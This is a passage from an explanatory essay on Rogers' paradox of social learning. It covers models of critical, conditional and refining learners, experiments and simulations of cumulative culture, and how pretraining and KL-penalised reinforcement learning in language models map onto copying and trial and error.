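In a population of critical learners with a fitness of 0.32, individual learners would do better and spread by natural selection. If nine failures in ten go unnoticed and these are the only two strategies, the population settles at 81% critical learners and 19% individual learners, with a mean fitness of exactly 0.40. Rogers' result holds again because a critical learner that hardly ever notices a failure is nearly a pure imitator.

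The opposite mistake, rejecting copies that work, does much less harm. If critical learners notice every failure but also reject half of the good copies and try for themselves instead, their success falls to 65%. If they reject nine good copies in ten, it is still 52%. At worst, a learner rejects every copy and does as well as an individual learner, minus the 0.02 lost to copying. Judging by these numbers, a check that has to err in one direction should reject good copies rather than accept bad ones, at least where the penalty for an attempt is as small as it is here.

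Even a reliable check may reduce fitness. In *Rapid evolution of social learning*, Franz and Nunn (2009) deduct a tenth of the benefit from critical learners for evaluating what they copied. In the worked example, a deduction of 0.1 would let pure imitators free-ride again, because before this deduction critical learners have an advantage of only 0.07 over them when everyone is a critical learner. Imitators would spread until they made up a third of the population. Mean fitness would be 0.73, still far above 0.40. The gain would disappear entirely if the check reduced fitness by more than about 0.23.

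### Copying when unsure

The students in the rabbit game had no such check. Kameda and Nakanishi never told them where the rabbit had been, and showed them only their total earnings after every five rounds. The students could still judge how much to trust their own information, because a search gave a clue that was sometimes strong and sometimes weak. A student who followed the clues alone would have guessed right about 67% of the time. The rabbit moved in a fifth of the rounds, so other players' guesses could be out of date.

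The table compares the paid version of the game with one in which searching was free.

| Condition | Average earnings | Correct guesses out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid search, alone | 841 yen | 37.2 |
| Paid search, in a group | 878 yen | 36.4 |
| Free search, alone | 1,211 yen | 40.4 |
| Free search, in a group | 1,264 yen | 42.1 |

Students in groups earned about 4% more than students who played alone, a small but statistically significant difference, whether or not they had to pay to search. When searching was free, the gain came from better guesses, since everyone had a fresh clue and could combine it with what others had guessed. When searching cost money, students in groups guessed slightly worse. Given that a correct guess earned 30 yen, their earnings imply that they paid for about 14 searches each, compared with about 18 for students who played alone. They saved about 60 yen on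 searches but lost about 24 yen through additional wrong guesses.

The experiment covered only one set of costs and one rate of change, so Kameda and Nakanishi also simulated the evolution of such learners. Each agent had three genes. The first determined whether it took on the cost of searching for a clue. The second set how strong a clue had to be for the agent to follow it instead of looking at what three members of the previous generation had done. The third set how strongly the agent favoured the majority among those three. They let populations of these agents evolve for 100,000 generations and compared them with populations that could not copy.

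Populations that could copy had higher mean fitness than those that couldn't in every setting tested, often with very few agents searching. When a search reduced an agent's fitness by 5.4% of the benefit of behaving correctly, fewer than 5% of agents in the population that could copy searched, compared with all of them in the population that couldn't.

Kameda and Nakanishi argue that the improvement comes from the second gene. Following the majority helps only those who copy, so it can't raise the fitness of individual learners, the flat line in Rogers' graph. An agent that searches and then copies when the clue is weak makes fewer mistakes than one that always relies on its own clue. Copying thus makes individual learning more accurate, which Boyd and Richerson had identified in 1995 as one way for copying to raise average fitness.

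These agents resemble conditional learners. If a search always gives the right answer, they never have a reason to copy after searching, and their advantage over a population without copying disappears. Likewise, conditional learners in the model of Enquist and colleagues behave exactly like individual learners if their attempts never fail. Critical learners still gain in that case, because a copied behavior that works saves them the attempt. In the simulations, the benefit of copying was greatest when searches were moderately accurate.

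### Which models escape the paradox

Aoki and Feldman examined eleven models of learning in a changing world and, for most of them, checked whether copying raised mean fitness. The paradox always appears in two of the models, Rogers' own and a 1996 model by Feldman and colleagues in which the world changes at regular intervals and never returns to an earlier state. Both contain only learners that always copy and learners that never do. Deffner and McElreath find in *When Does Selection Favor Learning from the Old?* that giving the population older and younger members to copy from does not by itself remove the paradox.

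In some models, pure imitators escape the paradox by driving out individual learners altogether, so the population's mean fitness is no longer tied to theirs. For example, suppose the world alternates between hot and cold. A behaviour that goes out of date will be right again after the next change, so imitators can do well by keeping both behaviours in the population. If learning for oneself carries a large enough fitness penalty, a population of imitators then has a higher mean fitness than one of individual learners. But nobody in it ever discovers anything, and Aoki and Feldman remark that this replaces one paradox with another, because the fittest population is one whose culture never develops.

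Franz and Nunn found another apparent way out of the paradox by dropping Rogers' assumption that genes change much more slowly than behaviour. In their simulations, individual learners become more common just after a change and less common while the world is stable. Even without critical learners, mean fitness was up to 120% higher than among individual learners alone. But part of this gain may come from their use of an ordinary average over the generations. Population growth multiplies across generations, so one very bad generation can undo several good ones. Aoki and Feldman therefore use the geometric mean, which accounts for this, and by that measure the similar 1996 model shows no gain.

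Aoki and Feldman report no paradox in the models where the same individual can use both kinds of learning, as long as the conditions allow copying to evolve. In the most surprising of these models, each individual learns for itself with some probability and otherwise copies without checking. In numerical calculations for a world that changes every second generation, mean fitness is higher than with individual learning alone, even though individual learning always succeeds in this model. Aoki and Feldman say the reason is unclear.

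The mixture probably works because it spreads risk. A family line that always copies does very well in stable generations and very badly after a change, while one that never copies does moderately well every time. A line whose members sometimes copy and sometimes learn for themselves avoids the worst losses and keeps some of the gains, without having to know when a change will come. Over many generations, it outgrows a line that never copies.

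So learners don't need a check to escape the paradox, but it lets them put their effort where it is needed. A learner that mixes copying and trial and error at random will sometimes make its own attempt when a good copy was available, and sometimes keep a copy that has stopped working. A critical learner with a good check avoids both mistakes. However, the models that show this treat success as all or nothing, and Ehn and Laland find that critical learning is no longer stable when learners can keep improving a solution with the same effort for each step.

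## Does it help to improve on what you copy?

Rogers' snerdwumps either behave correctly or they don't, but most human skills come in degrees. Ehn and Laland give the example of an axe. A plain rock works as a simple axe. Sharpening it or drilling a hole and fitting a handle improves it, but each step also makes the axe harder to copy in full. Cumulative culture is knowledge that each generation copies and adds to until it exceeds what one individual could work out alone.

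Rogers listed this kind of improvement among the things missing from his model. Ehn and Laland added it by arranging solutions in levels, each building on the one below.

### Pure imitation still fails

An individual learner in their model starts at level zero and works out each further level with probability a. It reaches level n or higher with probability aⁿ, so its average level is a / (1 − a), or 5.7 when a is 0.85. Each level adds one unit of fitness, and a round of learning lowers fitness by c however far the learner gets.

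A pure imitator copies each step of a solution correctly with probability f and stops at its first mistake. If f is 0.95, it copies a one-step solution in full 95% of the time, but a ten-step solution only 60%. The world changes with probability u, and a change makes every old solution worthless.

Let p be the share of imitators. The share of the population at level n or higher then settles at:

qₙ = (1 − p)aⁿ / (1 − p(1 − u)fⁿ)

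As p approaches 1, this falls to zero at every level. Imitators never add a step, and they lose some through mistakes, so a population of only imitators ends up with nothing to copy.

In Ehn and Laland's example, a is 0.85, f is 0.99, u is 0.01, and the fitness costs are 1 for individual learning and 0.2 for copying. The first imitator has a fitness of 5.06, compared with 4.67 for an individual learner. Their formulas imply that imitators then spread to about 55% of the population, where both types have a fitness of 4.67. Rogers' paradox still holds even though knowledge could accumulate, because imitators don't improve anything.

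A simulation, *The forces at hand* (2026), shows the same conflict between individual and population when individuals vary in how much attention they pay to others. Within one population, the most attentive quarter had slightly higher fitness than the least attentive quarter (19.93 against 19.69). But a population in which everyone paid full attention to others did about three points worse than one in which nobody did.

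### Copy first, then improve

The critical learner copies first and tries for itself only if the copy fails. It needs a new definition here because a solution at level 4 is neither a success nor a failure. Ehn and Laland have it accept any copy that reaches a set level, k.

When each level is worth the same, a round of individual learning is as worthwhile at level 50 as at level 0, because it adds a / (1 − a) levels on average whatever the learner already knows. If a round is worth the effort, selection would therefore keep raising the standard k until the learner never accepted a copy as it was. Such a learner is an individual refiner, which copies first and then always tries to improve on what it copied.

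A refiner's fitness equals an imitator's fitness plus an individual learner's fitness in the same population. A pure imitator therefore does worse than the refiners around it, because it avoids a fitness penalty of 1 but gives up the 5.7 levels it would have added by refining.

Conditional learners, which try first and copy only if that goes badly, also escape the paradox in this model, but they do worse than refiners. Suppose an elder has reached level 10, f is 0.95, and the learner can add five steps of its own. If it copies first, it picks up 7.6 of the elder's steps on average, and its own work brings it to level 12.6. If it tries first, it uses its five steps to rediscover what the elder could have shown it. Trying to copy the remaining five then brings it to only 9.3 on average. Copying works best on the lower levels, which more people have reached and which take fewer steps to reproduce,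 while individual learning works equally well at any level. An AI model that learns from human text before it learns by trial and error learns in the same order as a refiner.

Refiners also build on each other's work over time. As an illustration, I calculated average levels from the model's rules, with a at 0.85, f at 0.95 and no change in the world. The first generation has nothing to copy and reaches 5.7, and the next three reach 9.9, 12.4 and 13.8. Progress stops just short of level 15, where copying mistakes lose as many steps per generation as the refiners add. More accurate copying, for example through language or teaching, would raise this limit.

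Population size may also matter. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), which applies ideas about human culture to AI models trained on each other's output, describes a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich in which learners copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. In Henrich's model, a population that shrinks loses complex skills even if its environment stays the same.

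### When further improvement stops paying

Each improvement is often worth less than the last. A handle transforms an axe, but a slightly better handle hardly matters. Ehn and Laland represent this by making the benefit of a solution the natural logarithm of its average level. A round of individual learning still takes a learner from level k to k + a / (1 − a) on average, but it now pays only if:

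log((k + a / (1 − a)) / k) ≥ c

Solving for k gives the level at which a learner should stop:

k = a / ((1 − a)(eᶜ − 1))

If a is 0.85 and c is 1, this comes to 3.3, which Ehn and Laland round down to 3. A critical learner therefore does best by accepting any copy at level 3 or above. But in their example, where f is 0.9, the average fitness of the group is highest if everyone accepts only copies at level 6 or above.

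The difference comes from free-riding. A learner that has copied a level 5 solution could raise its expected level to 10.7 with one more round. This would add 0.76 to its fitness, but the effort would subtract 1. Selection therefore favors stopping, because the learner would lose 0.24 overall, even though anyone who copied it later would benefit from the better solution.

This free-riding is milder than in Rogers' model, because learners still improve poor solutions for their own benefit. But it can bring the paradox back if they are too easily satisfied. When k is 1, critical learners' fitness falls as they spread and ends up below that of individual learners. The more successful they are at copying an acceptable solution, the fewer of them experiment, so most stay at level k and higher levels become rare.

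Ehn and Laland calculated what share of a population's knowledge came from others under three successful strategies, and for most settings it was less than half. The share never exceeded 70% among conditional learners, could reach 90% among critical learners, and approached 100% only among refiners. All three groups relied most on copying when it was accurate and individual learning was difficult.

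### The cultural social dilemma

Learning also takes time that could go into raising offspring. In *A paradox of cumulative culture*, Kobayashi, Wakano and Ohtsuki study individuals who divide their lives between copying an elder, improving on what they copied, and reproducing. An individual's fitness is the amount of knowledge it reaches multiplied by the share of its life left for reproduction. One unit of knowledge is the amount an individual could discover in a lifetime spent doing nothing else.

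Individuals who spend time improving their knowledge have less time to reproduce, while others can copy that knowledge and use the time saved to have more offspring. Kobayashi and colleagues, who credit Wakano and Miura (2014) with recognising this as a social dilemma, test whether learning mainly from one's parents would solve it. It should help, because the benefits of learning would then go mainly to the learner's own descendants.

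The table shows their results for a very large population in which copying is fast enough that absorbing half of an elder's knowledge takes about 7% of a lifetime. The fitness in the third row and all of the last row are calculated from their formulas.

| Population | Share of life spent learning | Level of knowledge | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan if everybody followed it | 90% | 298 | 29.8 |
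| Equilibrium, 99% learn from a parent | 65% | 24.9 | 8.67 |
| Equilibrium, 90% learn from a parent | 48% | 4.33 | 2.26 |
| Nobody copies | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If everyone learned from a parent, selection would produce the best plan. But if only one child in a hundred learns from an unrelated adult, the level of knowledge falls by more than 90%. A family that spends longer learning has fewer children at first. It takes many generations of learning from parents to accumulate enough knowledge to make up for this, and a single child who learns from somebody else interrupts the process.

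By their formulas, individuals in the first three rows all spend the same share of their lives, a tenth, on individual learning. But at equilibrium they spend less time learning what their elders know, so each generation has less to build on.

A small population has the same problem even if everyone learns from a parent, because a family that puts effort into gaining knowledge may die out by chance before it benefits. With 100 individuals, the equilibrium level is again 24.9.

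The figures for real societies are well below 99%. A study cited by Kobayashi and colleagues found that the Aka of central Africa learn about 81% of their skills from their parents. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, knowledge of plants seems to come mostly from adults other than parents. If half of all children learn from a parent and copying is somewhat slower, the model predicts a level of about 1, compared with 20 under the best plan. People know more than they could discover in one lifetime, so something else must be keeping human knowledge up. One possibility is that people are rewarded when others copy their discoveries, which the model leaves out.

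Even so, the dilemma is less severe than Rogers' paradox. It removes most of the gain from culture, but at every equilibrium in the table the population is fitter than it would be without copying.

A similar pattern appeared in a computer tournament between strategies that people had designed. The tournament, reported in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024), offered €25,000 in prizes and received 51 entries. Each entry was a set of rules for simulated agents. In every round, an agent could discover a new behaviour, copy one, refine one it knew, or use one to earn a payoff. An agent that discovered, copied or refined a behaviour earned nothing that round.

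All agents did better in populations where earlier agents had refined their behaviour, but refining did not generally benefit the agents who did it. The disadvantage was fairly small, and the four best entries all refined when conditions were right. The winner largely stopped refining once it estimated that the behaviour around it was already good. By then, even a very simple strategy that copied one behaviour and used it for life could invade a population of sophisticated refiners.

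But blind copying was safer in the tournament than it would be in Rogers' world. A change in the environment altered a behaviour's basic payoff but left all its refinements intact, so highly refined behaviour never became worthless.

### Why cumulative culture is rare

Many animals have traditions. Boyd and Richerson cite a review that lists 97 examples from foraging alone, in species as different as baboons, sparrows and lizards. But few animals, if any, build on their traditions as people do. Boyd and Richerson offer an explanation in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (1996).

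They point out that a tradition can persist without true imitation. Suppose an early hominid discovers how to strike flakes from a stone. Companions who spend time around the same stones may each work it out from scratch. But if one of them finds a way to make better flakes, the improvement is lost when that individual dies. An animal that can learn the technique by watching can start from the improved version.

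Suppose that this ability lowers fitness by K, because it requires special mental machinery. In Boyd and Richerson's first model, animals with the ability copy a skill from an elder if they can, and otherwise try to learn it themselves. Let D be the value of the skill and a the chance of learning it alone, and suppose that copying and trying take equal effort. If each animal observes one elder, the ability can spread from rarity only if:

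K < a(1 − a)(1 − u)D

Once everybody has the ability, selection maintains it as long as:

K < a(1 − a)(1 − u)D / (u + (1 − u)a)

For a difficult skill, these conditions differ greatly. If one animal in twenty can learn it alone (a = 0.05) and the world changes once in a hundred generations (u = 0.01), the ability can spread only if it costs less than 4.7% of the skill's value. Once common, it can persist at a cost of up to 79%. The limits differ because only 5% of the animals around the first imitator have anything useful to copy, whereas in a population of imitators 84% have the skill. For a skill that half the animals can learn alone, the second limit is only about twice the first.

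The second model allows behaviour to improve gradually. In each generation, individual learning moves an animal a small part of the way towards the best behaviour. The first imitator can copy only one generation's learning, which is unlikely to make up for the fitness it loses by having the ability to imitate. In a population that has imitated for a long time, a newcomer can copy what many generations have learned.

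So selection can maintain a capacity for cumulative culture much more easily than it can get one started. Boyd and Richerson suggest that the capacity first evolved as a side effect. For example, understanding other animals' beliefs and goals may have helped our ancestors predict what others would do, and later made imitation possible. This explanation is speculative, but the barrier to getting started appears in both models.

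### Dividing up the work

Learners can also improve on each other's knowledge by specialising. Kharratzadeh and colleagues extend Rogers' model to two unrelated tasks, such as finding food and avoiding predators, and assume that nobody has enough attention to learn both well. A specialised hybrid learner puts all its attention into learning one task and copies how others do the second.

Suppose there are two tasks, each with five possible behaviours, and the one right behaviour adds 1 to fitness. Learning a task for oneself reduces fitness by 0.25, copying doesn't reduce it, and each task changes in one generation in ten. Their formulas give an average fitness of 0.70 for an individual learner who divides its attention between both tasks. In a population where half the learners specialise in each task, everyone has an average fitness of 1.57.

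Pure imitators can still invade in this example by copying both tasks. They spread until they make up a third of the population, but mean fitness falls only to 1.50, exactly what a learner would have if it could give both tasks its full attention. Rogers' argument still applies, but the population's fitness now settles at a much higher level despite the free-riding, because copying one task lets a learner do better at the other.

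In *Specialized hybrid learners resolve Rogers' paradox*, Kharratzadeh, Montrey and colleagues (2017) ran simulations with up to 300 agents and found that copying raised mean fitness in every setting they reported, most of all when the world was stable and each task had many possible behaviours. But specialists need access to each other, so spatial and social barriers make it harder for them to evolve, though a strategy called complementary copying reduces the problem.

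Combining other people's ideas is another way to improve on them, but someone still has to test the results. In *An Evolutionary Model of Recombination in Social Learning*, Whitaker, Quillien and Zhao simulate 200 agents who try to piece together a hidden string of nine digits. Individual learners discover single digits and attach them to fragments they already have. Social learners either only copy fragments or copy and combine them.

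Joining fragments helped populations improve faster and recover better when the hidden string changed, but how much they knew in the end depended on the individual learners. When individual learners kept only combinations that matched the hidden string, the population learned nearly all of it. When they kept every combination, progress stalled at about 80%, whichever kind of social learner was present, because strings with a few wrong digits spread almost as easily as correct ones.

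### What people did in programming contests

Some of the best evidence from people comes from 19 online contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) analysed 45,793 entries by 1,964 people. Each contest lasted a week and set a problem similar to finding the shortest route through many cities, where a better program was nearly always possible. A computer scored each entry for its results, speed and simplicity, then published the score and the code for anyone to copy.

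To measure copying, Miu and colleagues compared the lines of each entry with those of the leading entry at the time. Participants fell along a range, with three rough groups:

- "Incurable mavericks" always submitted programs very different from the leader's, and hardly ever took the lead.
- "Extreme conservatives" always stayed very close to the leader's program, and rarely took the lead either.
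- "Occasional mavericks" sometimes copied closely and sometimes did not, and were the most likely to take the lead.

Overall, 22% of participants took the lead at least once. In the statistical model, moving from the bottom to the top of the scale for average similarity to the leader multiplied a participant's odds of ever leading by about 31. Varying more from entry to entry had a similarly large effect.

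The result for variety calls for some caution because leaders submitted ten times as many entries as other participants on average, and anyone who submits more has more chances both to vary and to win. The 30% of contestants who submitted only one entry couldn't vary at all. The statistical model accounted for the average quality of people's entries, but not for how many they submitted. This objection applies less to the finding that leaders tended to stay close to the best existing program.

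Most progress came from refining existing programs. In an earlier study of the same contests, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, counted 16 successful small changes to the leading program for every successful leap to a very different one. Participants' programs also became more alike as each contest went on. But leaps brought larger gains, and others then improved on them in small steps. The people who made the leaps usually joined in this refining, so they did not work in isolation.

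The contests also suggest that reputation can counter the free-riding by giving people a private reward for improvements that everyone can use. Anyone could copy a new program as soon as its score appeared, and the prizes were little more than T-shirts, yet people kept making improvements. They competed mainly for reputation, which they earned by taking the lead. Other participants borrowed more from people who had led, even from their entries that did not take the lead. This held after adjusting for how well those entries scored.

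These were very good conditions for copying first and then improving. The score was quick and reliable, the best solution was public, and the problem stayed the same all week. People seem to cope less well when the world changes. *The experimental evolution of human culture* (2022) placed 4,800 people in evolutionary simulations with a changing environment and varied what they could learn from others. The participants showed some signs of adapting, such as checking what they copied, but their fitness fell sharply after each change. Many followed the majority, which made the losses worse.

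## How well does Rogers' model fit an AI trained on human text and then by trial and error?

A language model learns in the same order as a refiner, but Rogers' paradox still may not apply to it, because the paradox concerns populations and a single model isn't a population.

Rogers' model can be applied to the training of a single AI, treated as a learning strategy that is part copying and part trial and error, or to a population of many AI systems and people who can copy each other. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* takes the second approach, simulating an AI that copies the average of everyone and that people can copy in turn. The table matches the parts of Rogers' model to each reading.

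| Rogers' model | One model's training | A population of models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of individual learning | Computing power for rollouts, and the work of building checks | Experiments, research and RL, for whoever does them |
| Cost of copying | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Asking an AI, reading, or distilling another model |
| Environmental change | Facts, software and tasks that change after people wrote the text | The same changes, for everybody at once |
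| Cultural parent | The writers of the training text, and earlier models | Other people and AI systems |
| Check | A test suite, proof checker or reward model | Finding out whether the copied advice worked |
| Selection | RL favours some behaviours, and the developer chooses the training recipe | People and companies keep the ways of learning that serve them best |

Pretraining, in which an AI learns by copying human text, takes an enormous amount of computing, but little relative to how much the AI learns. The model gets a correction at every token. In RL with a reward only for the outcome, it learns roughly one bit from each attempt, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) points out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, and an attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

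The rate of change depends heavily on the subject. A proof that was right in 1900 is still right, so a model can safely copy it, but instructions for using software may be wrong within months. OpenAI's web crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended about four months before the model's release, so some of what the model copied was probably out of date by then.

Selection is the part of Rogers' model that fits AI training least well. In the model, selection acts on ways of learning by changing how many snerdwumps copy, whereas RL acts on behaviours by making some answers more likely than others. Pretraining and RL don't compete for offspring within a single training run.

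### What doesn't carry over

Nobody sets the share of imitators among the snerdwumps, so in the worked example selection pushed it past the best level of 61% to 89%. A developer who knew the best mix of imitation and trial and error could keep to it, although finding it may be hard. Free-riding can still occur between developers if one company pays for expensive RL and others distil the result.

A language model also has millions of cultural parents. Suppose one elder in a hundred knows the right method for doing something. A snerdwump that copies a random elder has a 1% chance of learning it, and otherwise never comes across it. A model that trains on text by all hundred learns roughly how often each method occurs. If it only imitates, it uses the right method about one time in a hundred, which is no better than the snerdwump. But because the model sometimes uses the right method, trial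 and error can find it.

Learning from everybody also has a drawback. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models tend to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. New situations are also where copying is riskiest for the snerdwumps in Rogers' model.

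Software can be copied exactly, which may be the biggest difference. The RL researcher Richard Sutton remarks in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* that every child has to learn about the world again, whereas an AI could learn something once and pass it on to the next AI as a starting point. Sutton thinks this would save far more than learning from people does.

Rogers' formulas give an idea of how much sharing discoveries could matter. In the worked example, individual learning used up half its benefit, so an individual learner had a fitness of w + 0.5b. If a thousand copies of an AI shared the effort of one discovery, each would lose only 0.0005b and have a fitness of w + 0.9995b. The first imitator would still have only w + 0.9b, so imitation of the previous generation couldn't spread.

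The calculation assumes that all the copies face the same problem and can absorb the discovery without harm, but neither is certain. Sutton warns that training a network on something new often damages what it had already learned, and that an AI that absorbs whatever its copies have learned elsewhere could absorb something that corrupts it.

Rogers also made all his individual learners equally able. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, simulated foragers that had to learn which mushrooms were safe but noticed only some of each mushroom's features. Copying helped most when the foragers had moderate ability. Weak foragers needed more help, but the foragers they copied were just as weak. In simple environments, weak foragers that let others' opinions shape their beliefs died sooner than those that ignored those opinions.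 A small AI model can avoid this problem by learning from experts or a much stronger model instead of its equals. The result matters more for models of similar ability that learn from each other.

### How a KL penalty weighs copying against reward

For a single model, there is an exact way to describe the balance between what it copied and what it finds out. A developer who uses a KL penalty trains the model to maximise this quantity:

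E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is its pretrained prior. E[r(y)] is the average reward of the answers π gives. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those same answers. The KL term is zero when the two models behave identically, and grows as π gives more probability to answers that were rare under π₀. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

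*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the best possible π, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing. This means that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies the prior probability of each answer by exp(reward/β). Physicists have long known distributions of this form, and control theorists used them in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered the result.

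Suppose the right method has a probability of 1% before training, or odds of 1 to 99, and earns a reward of 1 while every other method earns 0. Training multiplies the odds by exp(1/β). At β = 0.25, that is a factor of about 55, so the odds become 55 to 99 and the probability rises to 36%. The table gives the results for other values of β and for a much rarer method.

| β | Prior probability of 1% | Prior probability of one in a million | Prior probability of zero |
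|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.0003% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 2% | 0 |
| 0.05 | over 99% | over 99% | 0 |

With a very large β, the model stays a pure imitator and uses the right method 1% of the time. As β falls, the check counts for more and the copied habits for less. Resetting the starting point has a similar effect. If a developer trains to the optimum at β = 1 four times, making each result the next starting point, the factors multiply and the model uses the right method 36% of the time, the same as with β = 0.25. DeepSeek's resets every 400 steps loosened the tie to the pretrained model in this way, though real training may not reach the optimum each time.

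When several methods work, the formula keeps their relative probabilities the same. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible answers. The three right ones have prior probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. As the penalty β approaches zero, the wrong answers disappear and the right ones approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. With no penalty, a model that always gave the same right answer would earn just as much reward, so the objective doesn't preserve the variety that the model copied from people. Dymetman argues that a very small penalty doesn't reliably preserve it either, because a real network can't match the ideal solution exactly and tends to settle on a few right answers.

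*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the formula as a way of updating beliefs. The pretrained model supplies the initial belief, and the reward acts as evidence. At β = 0.25, a reward of 1 counts as 55-to-1 evidence for the right method. The term "prior" comes from this interpretation.

### Methods the model never tries

The last column of the table is all zeros because zero times any number is zero. The objective also rules out any method that π₀ would never use, because the KL term becomes infinite if π uses one, and no reward could make up for that. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) notes that the best policy can give exactly the same answers as the prior, and that there is a limit on how much more likely each can become. With rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is a factor of exp(1/β).

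Some developers drop the penalty, which removes the limit, but RL still learns from the model's own rollouts and can't reward an answer that never occurs. Although a language model gives every string of tokens some probability, a method can be too rare to make a difference. If the model writes sixteen answers to each question, as R1-Zero did, a method with a probability of 1% turns up in about 15% of the groups of answers. A method with a probability of one in a million turns up in one group in 62,500, and R1-Zero's whole training had about 333,000 groups.

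*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model learns nothing from the problems it never solves, which are the ones where it most needs new ways of reasoning. On this view, ordinary RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

There is evidence that this is too pessimistic. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a fair number of problems became solvable during RL even though the starting model had failed them in all 256 attempts. The starting model could still have had a small chance of solving them, since a model that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts would fail all 256 about 77% of the time. But the improvement on these problems was real, and training only on the problems that the model initially solved least often raised the number it could solve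 within 256 attempts.

One explanation, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends, is that RL strengthens the separate steps of a solution until the model can string them together. A model that gets each step right half the time would solve a ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raised its accuracy on each step to 90%, it would succeed about 35% of the time, even if it had never solved a ten-step problem before. So the prior needs to contain only the steps, not the finished method, provided the model has easier problems on which to practise them.

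### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

Researchers disagree sharply about how much an AI should rely on its prior. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitation can make an AI competent at many things but probably can't make it better than people in most important subjects. Human data doesn't contain the theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

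"Welcome to the Era of Experience" considers how an AI trained on human thinking from the past would have reasoned. Five thousand years ago, it might have explained physical events by spirits, and three hundred years ago by Newton's laws. People got past each of these stages by making predictions and running experiments. The paper warns that an AI that never does this becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A population made up entirely of imitators has the same problem.

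Silver and Sutton also want the reward to come from the consequences of the AI's actions. If an expert scores a cake recipe just by reading it, the AI can't discover a good recipe that the expert would wrongly dismiss. It can if people eat the cake and report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton would let users choose the goal and build the reward from relevant measurements, such as heart rate and sleep for somebody who wants to get fitter.

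The main example from recent AI in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs a computer can check. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. This shows that experience can supply far more data than imitation. But AlphaProof still began with imitation, so it isn't evidence against starting from human data.

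### Is a language model a prior at all?

Patel put that point to Sutton in the interview. He suggested that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so that it gets some answers right (the 1% in the worked example) and can then learn from experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about what is true or what is good to do, and that pretraining provides no standard for either, only what a person wrote next. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, so a model cannot have a prior about what is right to say.

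This objection works against a model that only imitates, but less well against one that is then trained with RL. The formula requires only that the right method be common enough for rollouts to find and that a check can then identify it, even if nobody built π₀ with the truth in mind. Sutton comes close to granting this when he says that people can supply prior knowledge where there is a goal, because the learner can test that knowledge. He also accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but sees mathematics as a special case, because an AI has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world by acting there.

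They also disagreed about how much imitation matters in people. Patel brought up Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals. In Sutton's view, understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

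Sutton is right that animals rarely imitate in the strict sense, although many, like the young rat, learn from each other in looser ways. But imitation can matter a great deal even as a small addition to trial and error, as the fate of Franklin's expedition suggests.

Sutton's more practical objection is that starting from human knowledge has turned out badly in the past. It need not in principle, but he argues that researchers become attached to the knowledge they put in and neglect methods that would improve with more computing. He admits that he is speculating about the psychology.

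In his reply a week later, Patel compares human data to fossil fuels, an analogy he takes from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Fossil fuels will run out, but no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Likewise, models first trained on human text have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody knew how to train a model to do that from scratch. He adds that people learn most of what they know, including language and law, from other people, by a process more like imitation than like RL from scratch.

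Patel also argues that imitation is itself a kind of RL, in which each attempt is one token long and the model is rewarded for predicting that token correctly. The two are similar in form, but imitation rewards the model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Patel accepts this and says the better question is whether imitation helps a model learn from the truth later.

Patel concedes to Sutton that today's models need far more data than an animal does, depend on a limited stock of human text, and don't keep learning on the job. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first, and then to build successors closer to what Sutton has in mind.

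Sutton leaves more room for agreement in a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that language models are both a good and a bad example of relying on computation, because they absorbed the internet at enormous scale but the internet is finite. He still objects to freezing a model's weights once people start to use it. He argues that the world is far too big for anyone to put everything into an AI beforehand, so it has to keep learning about the part it is in. Future agents would start as copies of earlier agents and keep learning, so they would still inherit knowledge, but from a cultural parent that had tested it.

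### Language models as a way of passing on culture

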